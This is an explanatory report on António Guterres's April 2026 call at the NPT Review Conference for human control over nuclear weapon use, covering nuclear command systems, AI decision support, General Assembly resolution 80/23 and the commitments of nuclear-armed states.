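# Guterres's April 2026 call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons

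## What Guterres said on 27 April 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its parties normally meet every five years in a Review Conference, where they assess how the Treaty is working and try to agree on what to do next. The eleventh conference opened at United Nations Headquarters in New York on 27 April 2026, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke to the delegates that day. He said the Treaty had to ensure that "until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humanity never cedes control over their use" (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties*).

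Guterres first asked countries to keep their existing promises under the Treaty, without conditions or delay, and he named the norm against nuclear testing, international inspection of nuclear programmes and measures to prevent nuclear war. He also asked the conference to prepare the ground for the Treaty to evolve. The sentence on human control is part of this second request, between a call to deal with new technologies and a call to widen access to peaceful nuclear science. So Guterres presented human control as something the Treaty still had to address, rather than as an existing promise that countries had broken.

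Arms control was in poor shape when the delegates met. New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired on 5 February. Guterres (2026) said at the time, in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, that the two largest strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Later that month Israel and the United States attacked Iran, an NPT party. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) lists the effect on nuclear diplomacy as still unclear. The quarrel reached the conference before it could get under way, when the United States and several allies objected to Iran's nomination as a vice-president, as Lennon reported for UN News in *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*.

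Guterres also told the delegates that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades. That is true only of usable weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Some of the increase comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces. The world total of 12,187, which includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, was still falling.

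### Reading the sentence

The grammatical subject of the sentence is the Treaty. Guterres asked that a legal instrument ensure human control of nuclear weapons, which is much more demanding than asking presidents and generals to keep control of them.

Guterres said that humanity must not cede control over the "use" of nuclear weapons. Software that schedules the weapons' repairs falls outside a rule about use on any natural reading. Software that warns a president of incoming missiles is harder to classify, because it doesn't fire anything but its output may determine whether anyone does. The word "cede" leaves a gap too, because it normally means to hand something over. If a government never delegates the launch decision, but its leaders come to accept whatever the screen shows them, it hasn't ceded control in that sense.

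The opening clause, "until nuclear weapons are eliminated", makes human control an interim measure. Guterres presumably included it so that people would not take a rule for managing nuclear weapons as acceptance of them.

The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence. Guterres had named AI three sentences earlier, together with quantum computing, as a source of new danger. He then said that the Treaty was not a relic and called for it to address the link between nuclear weapons and new technologies. The context leaves little doubt that he was thinking largely of AI, but his wording would apply equally to a launch device built from 1970s electronics. TASS, the Russian state news agency, omitted the remark about the relic and ran the passage as one continuous quotation, so AI appears one sentence closer to the demand for control.

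UN News changed Guterres's statement more. In Lennon's paraphrase, humanity must never cede control "over them", meaning the weapons. This is a considerably wider claim than the one Guterres made, because control over a weapon includes custody, transport, storage and maintenance as well as the decision to fire. The paraphrase also omits the Treaty and assigns the duty to humanity at large, so no particular party is responsible for it. Lennon described the demand as a UN view that Guterres was reiterating, which is fair because he had made similar appeals before and the General Assembly had adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems, in December 2025.

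Quantum computing comes up in nuclear debates mainly because a powerful enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems on which much present-day encryption rests. No such machine exists yet, but UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, which held an expert meeting on the subject five days before the speech, reports concern that adversaries may be collecting encrypted messages now to read later. In a document that DefenseScoop reported on, US defence officials listed the authorisation of nuclear weapons among the operations that insecure communications would endanger. Quantum sensors, a separate technology, might one day make missile submarines easier to find, though there is little evidence from real operating conditions.

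### The Treaty and its review conferences

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other party undertakes never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, it keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, and all parties commit under Article VI to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Diplomats call this the grand bargain. Many states without nuclear weapons think the five have not kept their side of it, which makes it harder to win their support for any new request at a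 Review Conference.

The Treaty has 191 parties if one counts North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes. Three of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel, are not parties, so a rule agreed at a Review Conference would not cover them. In practice, it would not cover North Korea either. It would still cover most of the weapons, since Russia and the United States alone hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda's figures.

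None of the Treaty's eleven articles deals with how a state commands its nuclear forces, including its warning systems, its software and who may order a launch. The word "control" appears only in other senses. In Article I the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and in Article II the other parties undertake not to receive them. Both articles plainly concern transfers from one owner to another, so they do not apply when a state automates its own launch system, although a lawyer might argue that the computer is a "recipient". In Article VI "international control" means the supervision of disarmament.

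The parties would have to amend the Treaty to write human control into it. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must vote for an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The same groups must then ratify it before it takes effect for anyone, so any one of the five can block it at either stage. That leaves two realistic ways to do what Guterres asked. States could negotiate a new agreement, which might also include the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Or a Review Conference could put the demand into its outcome document, the text the parties adopt at the end. An outcome document is a political commitment and does not change the Treaty.

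A Review Conference lasts four weeks. After a general debate, three main committees discuss disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses; their chairs draft reports, and the conference president works these into a single text. The parties adopt that text by consensus, so each in effect has a veto. According to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a briefing from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, five of the first ten conferences reached agreement. The parties last did so in 2010, when they adopted a 64-point action plan.

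Disputes over other subjects can block a sentence on human control, even if nobody much objects to it, because the whole document fails. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed after Russia objected to wording connected with its war in Ukraine. None of the three preparatory meetings held between 2023 and 2025 agreed on anything of substance, which was a bad sign for the 2026 conference. It closed on 22 May with no outcome document, the third in a row to do so according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

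### From warning to launch

Following a launch decision from start to finish helps show what "control over their use" might cover. The sensors, links, procedures and people involved are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

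It begins with sensing, in which infrared satellites watch for missile launches and ground radars track objects in flight. Machine learning could help sort the growing volume of sensor data. It could also search satellite images for signs that an adversary is preparing to launch, according to Saltini (2025) in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*.

The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way. The United States looks for confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Software can merge such inputs quickly, and might tell real warheads from decoys. Assessment can produce a false positive, which is a report of an attack that is not happening, or a false negative, which is a real attack that the system misses. Analysts disagree about how AI would affect the error rate.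 One argument in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, is that more accurate warning would make both errors rarer. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that heavier reliance on AI could increase the risk of both, and points out that there have been very few nuclear crises from which a system could learn. That scarcity is a real obstacle to the optimistic case, because engineers can train a model on test launches and simulations but have no data from a large nuclear attack.

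If the warning looks serious, an emergency call links the President with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the President's main military adviser) and other senior officers, who describe the attack and explain the options. Decision support fits most naturally at this advice stage. It is software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a human who decides. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, give a simplified example that spans several stages. Satellites detect a new launch, decision-support software works out the missile's path and likely effect, and a targeting program reorders the list of targets to match. Each output becomes the next program's input, so an early mistake can affect later steps.

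The President alone makes the decision. He may ask for advice, but the Congressional Research Service explains that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He can choose from prepared war plans, which an aide reportedly carries in a briefcase close by, or, if there is time, ask US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, to draw up another. Su and colleagues observe that governments' commitments on human control have so far centred on this stage.

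The next step is authentication, in which the President identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries. The codes confirm his identity but don't test whether the order is wise. The order then travels to the forces, partly through satellites hardened against attack and aircraft that relay messages to submarines. Saltini and colleagues see a strong practical case for AI at this stage, because people are too slow to find a working path for a message while an enemy is jamming or destroying the network. Finally, Strategic Command prepares and launches the weapons that the chosen plan requires.

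All of this may have to happen fast. A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide whether to fire before the first warheads landed. The President could also wait, because submarines at sea might survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early. But the option to fire before impact is the main reason faster software appeals to military planners.

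Saltini recounts that nuclear forces have used rule-based programs since the Cold War for missile guidance, targeting and the logistics of launch orders. These programs follow instructions that people wrote, and do badly in situations their programmers did not foresee. Deep-learning systems, including large language models, instead learn patterns from data. They can handle far more varied tasks, but their developers cannot fully trace how a given input leads to a given output. This is a problem for an officer who has minutes to decide whether to believe an output.

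How much NC3 uses the newer kind of AI is mostly secret. Kristensen and Korda write that AI and machine learning now contribute to many such systems, and that analysts assume they support maintenance, training and routine monitoring more than targeting or crisis advice. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI had begun by mid-2025. Part of their evidence is that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence about command systems, because the work they describe consisted of research tasks and tests of what the models could do in the nuclear domain. Their better evidence is that the general then in charge of Strategic Command had told Congress that AI was central to modernising NC3.

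Nuclear command arrangements differ between countries. Russia, like the United States, has a vast network from the Cold War under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to replace. In India and Pakistan, councils under the prime minister oversee the weapons. Chinese usage of "NC3" refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, according to Su and colleagues, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure. So two governments could sign the same sentence about AI in NC3 and mean different things by it. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, which makes it hard to say where the nuclear part begins.

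### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe people's role in operating such machines. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can approve or stop the action.

Automated retaliation is the usual example of nuclear weapons being used without human involvement. A government may fear that a surprise attack would cripple its NC3 before it could respond. According to the reasoning in *Out of the Loop Again*, an automated system such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand deters such an attack by making retaliation more certain.

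These definitions follow common usage, but states have not agreed on them. Su and colleagues found that each country has its own idea of what human control means and may equate it with a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some other arrangement. The difference between these arrangements is large for nuclear weapons, because a supervisor needs time to notice a mistake and step in, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

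The phrases also describe single stages of the decision process better than whole arsenals. A state could require the leader's approval for every launch and still let a program discard a radar signal as noise before any officer saw it, or drop an option from the list that the leader receives. A human would then be in the loop for the decision but not for the assessment. Guterres's sentence refers only to "use", so it leaves open whether humanity would have kept control in that case.

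## How the United Nations came to demand human control

In resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, five months before Guterres called for human control over the "use" of nuclear weapons, the General Assembly demanded human control over all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), not just the launch decision. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, which rests on the unusual claim that countries without nuclear weapons should have a say in how other countries decide whether to fire theirs.

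### The case for a universal rule

Supporters of a UN rule argue that control over nuclear weapons concerns every state, although governments normally treat the chain of command over their own forces as an internal matter. A nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in starting it, because fallout drifts over borders and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on other continents. Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2023 that any use of a nuclear weapon, in any place or context, would be a humanitarian catastrophe "of epic proportions" (*Secretary-General Urges Nuclear Weapons Consigned to History amid ‘Worrisome’ Arms Race*). On this view, a farmer in Kenya has an interest in whether a person in Moscow or Washington examines a missile warning before anyone acts on it. The argument goes back at least to the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, which concluded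 that all states should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war because the survival of humankind was at stake.

Having a stake in a decision does not by itself give anyone the right to regulate it, but the minimum rule would be modest. It would require only that people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and would leave every state's arsenal, targets and alliances as they are.

Supporters want a common rule rather than just separate national pledges, partly because outsiders cannot see how far a nuclear-armed state has automated its command system. According to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, non-nuclear states that favour disarmament say this uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like threats to another. They also expect it to cause problems for positive security assurances, which are promises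 to help a non-nuclear state that comes under nuclear attack or threat. Nuclear rivals face the same uncertainty about each other, so a government that suspects its opponent of automating for speed has a reason to do the same. Its own pledge would not remove that reason, but a shared rule might if the governments believed each other.

Supporters also argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible. In a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, Guterres called human responsibility and accountability the chief challenge raised by military AI. Tariq Rauf, former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, wrote in IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* that a traditional chain of command makes someone answerable at each decision point. If an automated system contributes to a catastrophe,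 he wrote, the blame might belong to the developer, the commander, the government or the algorithm.

A government that installed an automatic launcher would still answer for the result under the ordinary law of state responsibility, but there would be no individual who made the decision and could have refused. Few courts would be sitting after a nuclear war, so accountability matters mostly beforehand, because someone who knows the choice is theirs may hesitate. Rauf adds the strategic reason that adversaries and allies need to know who is in control and how that party decides.

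The most familiar argument for human control is the risk of error. States that sent their views to Guterres for the 2025 report worried about shorter decision times, technical failure, data poisoning (tampering with the examples from which a system learns) and excessive trust in the software. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that an enemy could use data poisoning to make a warning system ignore particular threats, and that the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis. Rauf cites the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist and the duty officer judged the report to be wrong. Rauf argues that a fast automated system could cut the time for such a correction from minutes to seconds.

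Some of the states that replied to Guterres made the opposite point, that AI could be more accurate than people. ORF also lists fewer false alarms among AI's plausible benefits. Even if better software reduced false alarms, a human check would still matter for those that remained, because a single uncorrected error could be enough to start a war. But the check would help only if the person had time to think and some reason for doubt other than the machine's own output.

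Human control does not protect anyone from a leader who decides to start a nuclear war. Supporters of the UN position concede this, which is why they treat human control as a minimum. When he launched his peace programme in 2023, Guterres said that reducing nuclear risk is urgent "but it is not enough", and that the weapons had to be eliminated. The General Assembly likewise affirmed in resolution 80/23 that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. The UN therefore always pairs its demand for human control with a demand that the nuclear-armed states give up their weapons.

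### Guterres's appeals before 2026

AI first appeared in Guterres's disarmament speeches as one item in a list. In May 2019, he listed it with cyber tools and hypersonic weapons as something countries were developing for war (Guterres 2019, *Secretary-General's video message on the Anniversary of the Launch*).

Guterres did not mention human control over the use of nuclear weapons when he addressed the Tenth Review Conference in August 2022. In that speech, *Future Generations Counting on Our Commitment to Step Back from Abyss*, he told the delegates that humanity was "one misunderstanding, one miscalculation away from nuclear annihilation", but he was referring to governments and their crises, from Ukraine to the Korean Peninsula. He called elimination the only guarantee against use. He also asked the parties to keep the Treaty "fit for purpose", the closest he came in the speech to his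 later request that the Treaty evolve.

Guterres's New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief of July 2023, treated nuclear weapons and AI separately. Its recommendations on eliminating nuclear weapons call for the states that possess them to commit never to use them, and for steps to avoid "mistakes or miscalculations", but do not mention human control or AI. *UN chief unveils new vision for peace across a ‘multipolar world’* (Global Issues, 2023) describes a separate priority area on new technologies, which includes AI and autonomous weapons.

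Guterres was also calling for human control by 26 September 2023, the International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons. In his speech that day, he called nuclear use a catastrophe of epic proportions and asked for dialogue on the "nexus" between nuclear weapons and emerging technologies such as AI. He said humans must "always be in control of and responsible for" any decision to use the weapons. He used the word "nexus" again in April 2026.

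Guterres made the next version of the demand in June 2024, in a video message to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit group. In *Warning ‘Risk of Nuclear Weapon Being Used Has Reached Heights Not Seen*, he said that until the weapons are gone, every country must accept that only people may decide to use them, "not machines or algorithms". This version specified the period before disarmament and asked countries to agree to what had been a statement of principle. In the same message he separately urged the NPT's parties to work towards consensus at the 2026 Review Conference, but he did not suggest that they settle there who decides on a launch.

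Guterres went further at the Security Council on 19 December 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, he called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming" and told members to "avoid it at all costs". Taken literally, that would also rule out AI in early warning and decision support. A few sentences later he returned to the more familiar demand that humans keep control of "decision making functions". His appeals over the following year concerned only the decision to use the weapons, so the broader wording looks more like emphasis than a change of policy.

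In the June 2025 report he narrowed his appeal to the nine states that possess nuclear weapons, urging them all to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. He repeated the point to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, saying that such decisions "must rest with humans — not machines" (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). Two days later his chef de cabinet, Courtenay Rattray, spoke to the General Assembly on his behalf. Global Issues' *Intensifying threat looms large as UN highlights the world’s growing nuclear arsenals* (2025) paraphrased Rattray as saying that nuclear states should keep nuclear warfare in human hands.

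### Resolution 80/23

The Secretary-General can make appeals, but only member states can adopt a UN position in their own name, and they did so that autumn. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, approved a draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December. The printed resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), does not name its sponsors. Its two pages contain nine preambular paragraphs, which give the reasons, and four operative paragraphs, which set out the decisions.

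The Assembly begins the preamble by affirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the "only absolute guarantee" against their use, and that measures to reduce the risk are urgently needed until then. It is concerned that AI could weaken human control, distort the information that leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond, above all in decisions to launch. It also raises the risk that AI systems could malfunction, be hacked or produce "hallucinations", the confident false statements that language models sometimes make. The Assembly warns that either kind of problem could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use.

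The Assembly's technical list misplaces "automation biases", describing them as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. Automation bias normally means people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, and the Secretary-General's report of six months earlier correctly connects it with poorly trained operators. The distinction matters because engineers can try to fix a fault in the data, but an officer who defers to a machine needs training, time and a second source of information. The operative paragraphs don't specifically address any of these.

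The rest of the preamble is more conciliatory. The Assembly takes note of statements on human control by China and the United States, and by France and the United Kingdom, and urges others to make similar ones. It also recognises that AI could help to verify disarmament. It does not mention any benefit of AI inside nuclear command systems, and several nuclear-weapon states gave this omission as a reason for withholding their support.

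In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight "is maintained" over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" extends the demand to older automation, despite the resolution's title. The demand covers the whole system, whereas Guterres usually spoke of control over the decision. The passive "is maintained" leaves out who must maintain control and oversight. The Assembly does not define either term, so a human on the loop might count as oversight.

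In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies stating that AI-enabled command systems will remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to put the policies into operation and tell relevant forums how, though only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning, the paragraph applies to five countries and leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The preamble credits all of the five except Russia with statements of this general kind.

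The phrase "initiate decisions" is awkward. It plainly rules out a computer ordering a launch by itself. But a missile alert also initiates a decision in a sense, because it triggers the emergency call to the president, and the Assembly can hardly have meant to forbid automatic alerts. A government could therefore accept the paragraph and still let software determine which warnings reach a person.

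In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses the urgent need to develop "common understandings" and confidence-building measures on human control, and it names meetings of parties to relevant treaties among the places to do it. The NPT Review Conference, then five months away, was an obvious candidate. In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly puts the subject on the agenda for its next session, in the autumn of 2026.

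The Assembly assumes that some states will put AI into nuclear command, and never asks them to keep it out. Its resolution is therefore milder than Guterres's call a year earlier to "avoid it at all costs", but broader than his usual formula, which covers only the decision to fire.

### The vote and its legal weight

The final vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani note that the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

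Many of the remaining abstainers were allies of the United States. Allies that depend on American nuclear protection could hardly vote against human control but may not have wanted to vote for a text that the United States opposed, and abstaining let them avoid both. Another vote on the same day fits this reading. The Assembly's annual resolution in support of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright, passed by 119 to 45 with 12 abstentions. Resolution 80/23, on AI, received almost the same number of votes in favour, but far fewer states opposed it and far more abstained. The totals cannot show which countries voted differently, but they suggest that resolution 80/23 won few votes beyond the ban's usual supporters and met much weaker opposition.

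Argentina was an unusual opponent of the resolution. It has no nuclear weapons, and in its submission for Guterres's 2025 report it had called for guarantees of "significant human control" over military AI, while warning against "general or premature regulations" that would limit legitimate defensive technology. Its vote is therefore poor evidence that it wants machines to launch missiles. The same is true of the nuclear-armed opponents, three of which the Assembly had just credited with supporting human control.

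"Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly uses, but it has no more legal force than "urges". Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can bind its members on some internal matters, such as their shares of the budget, but on peace and security it can only recommend. The Security Council can impose obligations, but five of the nuclear-armed states have a veto there. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded, with 141 votes in favour, that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, and Russia did not withdraw. Only the last paragraph of resolution 80/23 takes effect by itself, because it concerns the Assembly's agenda, which the Assembly controls.

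A resolution can still be evidence of what states believe the law to be, and such beliefs, together with consistent practice, can create customary international law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice examined a series of Assembly resolutions declaring nuclear use illegal. It found that they did not prove a legal rule, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, because the states whose conduct it concerns did not vote for it.

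The resolution's remaining effect is political pressure. Mennesson and Harjani think it created expectations about responsible conduct, and they take the opposition of four NPT nuclear-weapon states as a sign that those states foresaw such expectations and wanted to guard against them. That is plausible, though a government may also vote no because it finds a text one-sided. The resolution gives diplomats agreed wording to quote and, as long as the Assembly keeps renewing the agenda item, a fixed occasion each year to ask questions. It doesn't give them a shared definition of human control. Vladislav Chernavskikh, a researcher at SIPRI, told IPS that states still lacked one in March 2026.

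### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Resolution 80/23 is easy to confuse with two other lines of UN work, which have different subjects and much wider support. One concerns military AI in general. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Assembly first took up that subject in 2024, after governments had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN.

In resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the UN General Assembly affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to decommissioning, and encourages states to continue their discussions. The preamble mentions human judgment and control over the use of force as examples of safeguards, but the resolution does not mention nuclear weapons.

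Resolution 79/239 nevertheless helped to produce the nuclear resolution. It asked Guterres to collect states' views, and several states raised concerns about AI in nuclear command systems. His June 2025 report included those concerns and his own appeal to the nine nuclear-armed states. Six months later the Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution, 80/23, whose preamble repeats a sentence from resolution 79/239 on the growing military use of AI almost word for word.

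On the day it adopted the nuclear text, the Assembly also adopted resolution 80/58, a successor to the general text. That resolution convened informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report.

The other line of work concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Guterres calls them "killer robots". In July 2023, he told the Security Council that his forthcoming policy brief would call for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit those that function without human oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*, 2023). Stop Killer Robots, the main civil-society campaign, had asked for the brief to support a legally binding instrument guaranteeing "meaningful human control".

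A nuclear missile need not be an autonomous weapon in this sense, because people may have chosen its target years in advance and it cannot select another. The danger that resolution 80/23 addresses arises before launch, in the systems that report an attack, frame the options and pass on the order. A treaty banning killer robots might not cover any of those systems. The campaign wants a legal ban, while the Assembly asks in resolution 80/23 for published national policies and further discussion.

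| Resolution of 1 December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | China, India, Pakistan |
| Military AI in general (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
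| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China |

France and the United Kingdom opposed only the nuclear resolution, and India and Pakistan abstained only on that one. These four governments evidently had difficulties with this resolution, not with the UN discussing AI and war in general. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against all three resolutions, so it is unclear from their votes whether they objected to the nuclear text specifically or to UN work on the subject more widely.

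### The speech of April 2026 and what followed

By the time Guterres addressed the Eleventh Review Conference, he had held for more than two years that humans should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He had put this principle first to all countries and then to the nine states that possess the weapons. His new demand at the conference was that the NPT itself secure human control. He had not mentioned AI in his address to the previous review conference. The demand matches the General Assembly's call to take the matter to meetings of treaty parties, although he did not cite resolution 80/23.

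The Assembly decides by majority, so it could adopt a demand that every nuclear-armed state declined to support. A Review Conference needs consensus, so any sentence on human control that it adopted would have had the agreement of all five nuclear-weapon states, which resolution 80/23 lacked, but each of them could also block it. By choosing the conference, Guterres also left out India, Pakistan and Israel, which his June 2025 appeal had covered but the NPT does not.

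Guterres also narrowed the demand. The General Assembly had called for human control over command systems, while he asked for it over the use of nuclear weapons. This was a sensible concession if he wanted to offer the five nuclear-weapon states something they could accept, since they had already said the most about use.

After the conference failed, Guterres's public statements on AI became more general. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*, he told governments in Geneva on 6 July that some decisions must remain "forever human". The meeting was about civilian AI. When he discussed the battlefield, he said that his main concern was autonomous weapons, and he did not mention nuclear launch. Eleven days later in Shanghai, Guterres (2026), in *Secretary-General*, said that humans must keep control over "every life-and-death decision", which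 surely includes a nuclear launch, though he did not say so.

Guterres followed the same pattern in September. On the 16th he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, but not nuclear weapons, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). On the 22nd he gave his final address to the General Assembly, according to Slodkowski's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). He asked states to resolve that life-and-death decisions "must never be surrendered to machines", as quoted in Moyo's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (2026). He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, saying that rivals had found ways to manage them during the Cold War and that AI now needed the same urgency.

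Speaking about nuclear disarmament on 29 September, he warned that advances in technology were raising the odds of "mistake and miscalculation" and called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for nuclear disarmament efforts* (2026) reports no demand that humans make the launch decision. The closest line is "these devices of death must never decide the fate of humanity", where "devices" refers to nuclear weapons.

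## What nuclear-armed states had already promised

Almost four years before Guterres's speech, three of the five nuclear-weapon states (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. Their wording was broader than his, covering the information that reaches a leader as well as the leader's decision. Later promises included more countries, most importantly China, but some covered much less of the process. None of these promises is a treaty obligation, and Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable public pledge.

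### The wording of 2022

The three governments made their promise in a working paper, a document that delegations submit to a conference to set out a position or proposal. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) is dated 29 July, three days before the Tenth Review Conference opened. In it, they pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

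"Employment" is the military term for use, so the core of the promise matches Guterres's sentence. The words "informing and executing" extend it to the steps before and after the decision. Informing the decision includes the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the software that analyzes their signals and the briefing that officers give the President. Executing it includes authenticating the order, transmitting it and launching the weapons. The governments did not mention AI, so the promise applies to any kind of automation.

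The word "critical" limits the promise. The three governments never listed the actions they consider critical, so each can decide for itself. Almost anyone would include the judgment that missiles are on their way. It is less clear whether a program that filters out radar noise counts, because its operators might call it routine even though it could discard the track of a real missile.

The three governments also said they were ready to work with others on measures to reduce nuclear risk "that the Review Conference could endorse", and listed human control among them. So Guterres's idea of using the NPT for this purpose had a precedent among the states he needed to persuade. But the paper's first paragraph made a joint text with Moscow unlikely by condemning Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine".

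The US Department of Defense made a similar commitment that October in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of American nuclear policy. It said the United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". That is stricter than "involvement", because a human in the loop has to approve the action. The commitment also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which the working paper doesn't mention separately. "In all cases" includes a war in which an attack has already damaged the command system, when automated retaliation would be most tempting.

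Britain has its own, shorter formula. In its submission to UNODA for Guterres's 2025 report on military AI, it said it would ensure "human political control of its nuclear weapons" at all times. The Ministry of Defence had used almost the same words in its AI policy of June 2022. The word "political" suggests that the main point is for an elected leader to decide. The formula covers the weapons as a whole but does not specify what Britain requires of its warning systems. France wrote at length about human control of military AI in its own submission but did not mention nuclear weapons, so the working paper remains the clearest French commitment among the three countries' joint efforts.

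### How firmly these statements bind

The 2022 American promise was made in a posture review, which is executive policy that a president can change without asking Congress or telling anyone. Its status is already uncertain. The current administration has suggested that it will not carry out a posture review, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, so no new review has confirmed or replaced the promise. The Center's 2026 handbook for NPT delegates represents American policy with excerpts from the 2018 review, from Trump's first term, rather than the 2022 one. Meanwhile, the commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, according to Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

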